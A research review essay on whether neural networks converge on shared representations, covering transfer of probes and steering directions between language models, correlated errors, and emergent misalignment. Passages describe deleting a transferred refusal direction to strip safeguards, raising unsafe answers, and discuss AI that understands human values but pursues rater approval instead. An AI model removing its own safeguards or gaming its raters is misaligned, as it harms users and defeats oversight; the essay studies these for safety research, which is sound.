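Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, accepts the algebra but argues that the theorem doesn't apply to these experiments. If both members of every pair show exactly the same scene, the network gets no information about how different scenes relate. In a world of three equally common scenes (a dog, a cat and a bus), a network with a one-dimensional embedding could give them the values 1.22, −1.22 and 0, or 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. Both solutions meet the conditions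 and have zero loss, but they are uncorrelated, and no rotation turns one into the other.

The theorem avoids this problem if the pairs also connect different but related scenes in a way that leaves only one solution. But the experiments don't meet another of its conditions because, as Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge, a caption doesn't identify everything in its photograph. Li concludes that the results are still evidence that good views improve alignment, but don't show that the networks converge up to a rotation.

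### Could shared training data explain the agreement?

Language models learn from similar collections of web text, and vision models from photographs that people chose to take and publish. Two models might develop similar representations because their training data cover the same selected parts of the world. Huh and colleagues raise the related concern that researchers often aim for humanlike systems and may steer them towards humanlike representations.

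Networks don't need to train on the same examples to develop related representations. Umar and Laio's photograph classifiers did so from separate sets of images, although both sets came from the same collection and both networks started from the same weights. Mahner and colleagues compared seven models that differed only in their web-scale training data. Their universality scores varied less than those of seven models chosen at random, but all seven datasets still reflected what people put online.

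Narrowing the range of training data had a clearer effect. Among four otherwise identical models, the one trained only on faces had a universality score of 0.056, while the three trained on varied objects scored between 0.102 and 0.106. The range of subjects in the training data can therefore matter more than the particular examples.

Training on the same data isn't enough for strong agreement either. Mahner and colleagues also compared 25 networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks, from removing noise to recognizing objects. Groups of networks with related tasks averaged only 0.05 to 0.12, against a median of 0.22 for all 162 models. The groups trained to recognize objects or scenes scored highest. Balestriero and LeCun's text networks also learned from the same texts, yet the training objective made a large difference.

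The data explanation is partly compatible with the Platonic hypothesis, which also attributes convergence to statistics that different datasets share. Those statistics could come from the world or from human habits of recording it. To test this, one could train some models on web photographs and others on continuous recordings from cameras that nobody aims, then compare all the models on scenes from neither source. If agreement rose with ability within each group but not between the groups, human selection would explain much of the trend.

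### A shared representation or a shared mechanism?

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the apparent alignment may partly reflect chance correlations, and that a stronger hypothesis would have to explain how systems use their representations. The corrected neighbour scores largely resolve the first concern. *Plato's Key* partly addresses the second by showing that transplanted states change the recipient's answers in the predicted way.

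Even interchangeable representations don't imply a shared mechanism. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both start from numbers arranged on circles. If a Clock network and a Pizza network used the same frequencies, a rotation might align their representations of the numbers almost perfectly, but the Clock network would multiply coordinates while the Pizza network would work from midpoints.

A question with an intermediate step could reveal such differences in language models. To name the capital of the country where the Louvre stands, a model could first identify France and then retrieve Paris, or it could connect the Louvre directly to Paris. Replacing the representation of France with one of Italy partway through the computation should produce "Rome" in a model that uses the country as a step. The swap should have little effect on a model that takes the direct route, even if both models represent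 France and Italy in compatible ways.

To find out whether mechanisms become more alike as models improve, researchers would need to repeat this test on models ranging from weak to strong, using only questions that all of them answer correctly. Otherwise, agreement could rise just because the stronger models got more answers right.

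## What convergence would let us predict about future systems

If networks converge, researchers should be able to use findings about today's models to predict something about models that nobody has trained yet. How much carries over depends on how different the new system is. Researchers could reuse a circuit diagram, the most detailed kind of finding, which shows which parts of a model perform each step. They could also reuse a probe, which is a formula that detects a property from a model's internal activity, such as whether a statement is true, or a steering direction, which is a vector that changes the model's behaviour when added to that activity. If none of these fits the new system, researchers still have a hypothesis about what to look for.

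| New system | What might carry over |
|---|---|
| Another seed of the same model | The steps in a circuit diagram, but not the locations of its parts |
| A larger model in the same family | Probes and many steering directions, through a map between the two models |
| A new architecture or training task | Some probes and steering directions, often with a weaker effect |
| A system found by another kind of search | A hypothesis about the abstract algorithm |

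### Another seed or a larger model

Even the same model trained from a second seed needs its own circuit diagram, because different heads and neurons may do the same job. Heads in the middle layers match especially poorly across seeds. We can predict the steps of the computation more reliably. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted differing circuits from single Pythia models, and these circuits did one another's job with an efficiency of 81% to 97%.

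A larger model usually has longer activity vectors, so researchers need a map between the models to use a small model's direction in a larger one. They run the same texts through both models and find the linear map that best predicts one model's activity from the other's. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did this within three model families in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. Probes transferred from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. Steering was less reliable. Directions for changing the language of a response, taken from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, worked well in the 9-billion version for some languages and poorly for others.

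In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) also steered the larger Gemma model with directions from the smaller one. Their hypothesis covers only models with the same tokenizer and training data, and a new generation of models may change both. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports similar transfers from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

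### Moving tools between model families

The largest test covers 11 language models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used unlabeled text to fit a linear map for each of the 110 ordered pairs of models. They then transferred three tools between models: a refusal direction, which makes a model decline requests; a correctness direction, which scores candidate answers; and a probe for positive or negative sentiment. The table gives each transferred tool's effect as a share of the effect of the receiving model's own tool. A negative figure means that the transferred tool did worse than no tool.

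| Text used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness, ARC science questions | Correctness, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| The same, plus prompts like those the tool works on | 102% | 88% | 98% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% |
| School mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |

Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect. Model size made little difference once the map's data included relevant prompts. A direction from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters steered one with 70 billion at 101% of full strength.

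The choice of text matters because a linear map can carry only what varies in its data. For each independent direction in the source model, the fitted map keeps a share

s / (s + λ),

where s measures how much the data vary along that direction and λ is a penalty that keeps the map's entries small. Suppose a refusal direction consists of two equal parts, with s = 99λ for one and s = λ/9 for the other. The map keeps 99% of the first part and 10% of the second, so the carried direction is about 39° off even if the two models otherwise correspond perfectly. Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a coverage score, the share of a tool's length that survives the shrinkage. Refusal directions with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%.

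The near-perfect results are weaker evidence of convergence than they look. Once the data include harmful and harmless prompts, the map learns where the new model puts each group, and the refusal direction is the difference between the two averages. Fitting the map on ordinary questions is the stricter test, and it recovered 54%. Building the refusal direction directly in the new model from the same 32 prompts recovered 97%. Carrying a direction over had a clearer benefit for correctness on ARC, where methods without labels failed in the new model and the carried direction recovered 88%. In every case, fitting the map required access to the new model's activity, so it can't be done before the model exists.

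Probes seem to transfer between models better than steering directions do. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared the two in three models from different families, using maps fitted on neutral text to transfer them. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their performance above chance, while transferred steering directions kept 44% to 93% of their effect and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. By rules set in advance, nine of the comparisons were inconclusive. The probe scores were also near the maximum of their scale, which favored the probes. On a scale without that limit, probes kept 65% to 79% and still did better than steering in nine cases.

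### New architectures and other kinds of search

All these models read text from left to right and predict the next token. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) also tested FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads text in both directions. A small network translated one model's internal state into another's. The translated state identified the right question among 20 between 45% and 50% of the time for three pairs of left-to-right models, but 5% of the time, which is chance, when the receiving model was FLAN-T5.

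Cárdenas Piepereit also inserted translated states into left-to-right models while they generated text. This moved the output towards the right question in only one of three pairs, where it succeeded in 23% of 30 trials, compared with none for a control. The experiment is small, and one pair can't establish that the direction of reading was the cause. But it shows that a state can be translatable without having the expected effect.

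The location of a mechanism is also hard to predict. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that researchers can switch models from four families between English and Chinese, but the layers where this works best differ substantially. A researcher who knows that a model has a language direction still has to search for the right layer.

A bigger change is to replace a language model with an image classifier that has never seen text. Murphy and Brostow (2026) compared the two in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each word or image class, they found the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce it. They then fitted one rotation between the two models' directions on some of the class names and tested it on others. Once rotated, a language model's direction for a word raised the odds of the matching image class about 20-fold, and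 transfer worked both ways for all 437 pairs of models.

The effect was only 20% to 23% as strong, in log-odds, as the effect of the receiving model's own vector. About two thirds of it also applied to closely related classes, so a vector for one breed of dog may mostly have represented "dog". Vision networks trained without labels did not align with language models in this way, so the agreement may depend on training both systems to name things.

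A steering direction for a transformer has no counterpart in a program evolved by AutoML-Zero, which is a few dozen lines of code with no residual stream. Researchers could carry over only a hypothesis, for instance that the program changes each weight by the error times the input. Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers as an open problem even for neural networks.

### Do shared concepts imply shared goals?

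One optimistic argument about AI safety relies on convergence. If human concepts are natural abstractions, a capable AI will learn them without anyone defining them. Researchers could then find the AI's concept of harm or honesty and train it to act on that concept. They would not have to write down what people value, which is one of the hardest parts of alignment.

The transfer experiments support the first step for simple concepts such as sentiment. It is less clear that "what people would want on reflection" is as natural a category as "dog". But the main objection is that a system can represent human values without pursuing them, just as a swindler needs to know accurately what the victim wants but does not try to provide it.

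Language models show a simple version of this gap between representing something and acting on it. Sadeghi and Becker found that the direction that best detects true statements works poorly for making a model prefer them. With side effects held equal, it had 21% to 64% of the effect of the plain difference between the averages for true and false statements. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that simple probes without a penalty on their weights pointed 85° to 90° away from the directions that researchers found by intervening in the model. Adding a well-chosen penalty reduced the angle to between 26° and 29°. A successful probe therefore doesn't establish that the model uses the concept where the probe finds it. Finding a model's goals would be harder still, because goals appear in choices across many situations.

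Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case for alien goals in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their account, developers grow an AI instead of designing it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and it keeps whatever internal drives happen to produce those outputs. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced creatures that enjoy ice cream and use contraception. They expect an AI's preferences to be just as indirectly related to its training, and to depart from human wishes once the AI has more options. They don't think that predicting human writing makes a system human inside, and they expect the AI to understand what people want without caring about it.

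Evidence of shared concepts does not refute this argument, because Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a powerful AI to understand people. The two sides disagree about what training selects once a model has those concepts. Optimists can argue that acting on an existing concept of helpfulness is the simplest way to score well. But a capable model will also have a concept of what its raters approve of, and acting on that would score just as well in training. The analogy with evolution is not decisive either, because evolution could not inspect its products or correct them midway. A more direct test would be to train models from many seeds in the same way, then put them in situations where helping people and pleasing raters require different actions.

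### Shared failures

Networks can also converge on the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that two models both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On another, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

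These shared errors limit the value of asking several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

This agreement is in outputs, so it is weak evidence of shared mechanisms. Shared training data could cause it, and so could wrong options that would also fool people. As models improve, the questions they still miss may increasingly be ones that are misleading or have a faulty answer key, which would raise agreement without the models' mechanisms becoming more similar. Comparing the models' errors with those of human test-takers would help separate these explanations.

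A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, a failure called emergent misalignment. In "Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment" (2025), Soligo and colleagues found similar internal directions for this behaviour in models fine-tuned on different datasets, mostly with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

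Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, repeated the comparison with a wider range of data:

| Fine-tuning datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and the same content written as code | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |

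When Soligo and colleagues took the misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, misalignment increased. The convergence they found therefore depends partly on the format of the training data.

Within one format, the agreement extends to individual attention heads. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned one Qwen model separately on medical, financial and sports advice. For each version, they ranked attention heads by how far they pushed the model in its misaligned direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three versions. Restoring the original outputs of each version's top five heads reduced misaligned answers from 39% to 23%, from 51% to 13% and from 42% to 11%, while restoring random heads in the same layers had little effect. The test used only nine prompts,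 but it included 16 responses to each prompt per condition.

These fine-tuned versions all start from the same trained weights, so they are branches of one search. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) suggests that they use something already in the original model. Blocking the relevant subspace left no misaligned answers, while blocking a random one of equal size left 27.5%. Models that were separate from the start provide a better test of convergence, but the evidence from them is weaker. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) transferred misalignment directions between four model families. These directions reduced misaligned behaviour, but random directions of the same size worked about as well. The map's data may explain some of this, as with refusal. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues compared eight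 models in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) and found that similar rates of misalignment can also hide very different behaviour.

### Does convergence undercut theories of AI risk?

Trask (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, draws much bolder conclusions from *Plato's Key*, the study that rotated internal states from one language model into another. Trask concludes that companies are spending billions of dollars on copies of nearly the same AI, and suggests that 99.99% of training recreates existing neurons. *Plato's Key* gives no such figure. It moved internal states rather than neurons, and only for simple facts. Even among GPT-2 models that differ only in their random seed, very few neurons have consistent counterparts.

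Trask's inferences also need more than the premise, even if it were true.

**Cheaper training, then a jump in ability.** Trask expects companies to transplant old neurons and spend their computing power on new ones. Chen and colleagues tried something similar by connecting the early layers of the smaller Gemma model to the later layers of the larger one. The combination had a prediction error of 3.28, worse than either model on its own (2.52 and 2.36). Their method did save 30% to 50% of the computation needed to train sparse autoencoders on a larger model, but sparse autoencoders are used to study models, not to build them.

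Convergence alone would not let us predict that AI will plateau. Trask expects a plateau because he thinks AI gathers concepts from the world and will run out of them. But two students with the same textbook will know the same things, and we can't tell from their agreement how much is left to learn. A system can also become more capable by combining concepts it already has.

**Danger from self-improvement.** Even if convergence implied a ceiling on self-improvement, it would not show whether that ceiling is low enough to make people safer. The arguments for catastrophic risk require an AI that greatly exceeds human ability, not one with infinite intelligence. Trask compares an AI that improves itself to an oil rig, which can become more efficient but can't create more oil. If transplants made training much cheaper, as Trask predicts, self-improvement might even speed up before reaching the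 ceiling.

Finding the same neurons in models trained on different data can't by itself settle whether training on copyrighted work is legally defensible. Trask argues that such a finding would mean training extracts existing information and creates nothing, which would weaken some defences of the practice. But a theorem is still a discovery when two mathematicians find it independently.

**A public library of neurons** would require parts that work in many models with little adjustment. Steering directions come closest, but they need a new map for each pair of models and often a new search for the best layer. Armstrong and colleagues did not test circuits.

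**Solvable interpretability.** This inference has the most support, since researchers have moved several concepts between models. Trask expects them to eventually isolate and remove dangerous abilities, but moving a concept doesn't show that they have found every way a model could use it. The same methods can remove safeguards. When Armstrong and colleagues deleted a transferred refusal direction, the share of responses to harmful prompts that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe rose from 6–8% to 33–54%.

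Trask also expects that it will become possible to credit the sources of an AI's knowledge. Convergence would seem to make this harder, because if many datasets lead to the same concept, finding that concept in a model doesn't show which dataset it came from.

### Can weaker models interpret stronger ones?

If a small model has the same concepts as a large one, people could study the small model to interpret the large one. The successful transfers from 1 to 70 billion parameters support this for concepts that both models have. Concepts that only the larger model has are harder to interpret this way. Chen and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder carried up from a smaller model can detect features only in a subspace with no more dimensions than the smaller model has. If the models have 2,000 and 3,500 dimensions, at least 1,500 dimensions of the larger one are out of reach. In the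 larger Gemma model, the carried autoencoder left as much as 42% of the variance unexplained. Further training could reduce that share, but it would require studying the larger model directly.

Kim and colleagues describe a similar limit in models that grade other models. A judge that relies on its own answers marks mistakes it shares as correct, so it overrates weaker models. It also marks a stronger model's correct answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong. This suggests that a weak model used to interpret a stronger one would be least reliable where the stronger model has learned more.

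Two results on weak supervision concern how to train a stronger model. Neither shows that a weaker model can explain what a stronger one is doing, though people sometimes cite such work as evidence that it can. In one experiment, Anthropic used a model with half a billion parameters to train one with 4 billion, and measured how much of the performance gap between them the student recovered. It recovered 23% with methods refined by human researchers and 97% with methods developed by AI agents. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that AI-designed training methods for reducing failures such as deception also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

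### The mechanisms that get published

Researchers tend to publish circuits they can recognize, and recognizable parts seem more likely than others to recur across models. The few neurons that GPT-2 models share usually have a clear interpretation, while researchers found no clear meaning in most of the least universal dimensions of vision models. Suppose 30% of a model's parts recur in other models, and researchers can make sense of 80% of those but only 20% of the rest. Then 63% of the parts they understand would recur, more than twice the true share.

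Selection can also enter through experimental design. Armstrong and colleagues counted only receiving models in which the native tool worked. They excluded one Mistral model as a target for refusal because it refused just 9% of harmful requests to begin with. This was reasonable because there was little effect to recover, but a forecast about a new model would have to include the chance of finding little or no effect there. To correct for selection, researchers could choose heads or features at random before looking at them and report how many they failed to explain.

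### Forecasts to register in advance

Researchers can already use a model's internal activity to predict some of its later behaviour. Li and colleagues used the original model's activity to measure the distance between each prompt and the fine-tuning data. Prompts closer to the data tended to get more harmful answers from the fine-tuned model, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 settings. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly predicted alignment scores from activity recorded before fine-tuning. Researchers could register forecasts like these before anyone examines a new model. The thresholds below are rough suggestions based on the results so far.

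| System | Forecast | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds of a small language model | Randomly chosen heads match worse in the middle layers than in the first | Equal or better matches in the middle layers |
| Several larger models from known families | With a map fitted on ordinary questions, carried refusal directions average 35% to 70% of the native effect | An average outside this range, or random directions that do as well |
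| A language model from a new company | When it and an existing model both miss a four-option question, they agree more than half the time | Agreement close to one third |
| A model fine-tuned on harmful advice | Prompts closer to the training data get more harmful answers, with a correlation of −0.5 or stronger | A correlation near zero |
| An image classifier trained without text | A language model's vector raises the matching class, at less than half the strength of the classifier's own | No effect, or a much stronger one |
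| An evolved learning program | On new data, most of its weight changes reduce the error in roughly the direction of the gradient | Good learning with updates unrelated to the gradient |

Forecasters would have to fix the layers, the text used to fit the maps and the control directions in advance, because choosing the best layer afterwards raises the scores. They should also keep the gap between the criteria for success and failure narrow, since a wide gap left most of Sadeghi and Becker's comparisons without a verdict. Supporters of each view could then assign their own probabilities to the same outcomes. For the evolved program, supporters of the task view should expect gradient-like updates even if the listed operations make them awkward to build, while supporters of the search-space view should expect them mainly when the operations make them easy to build.
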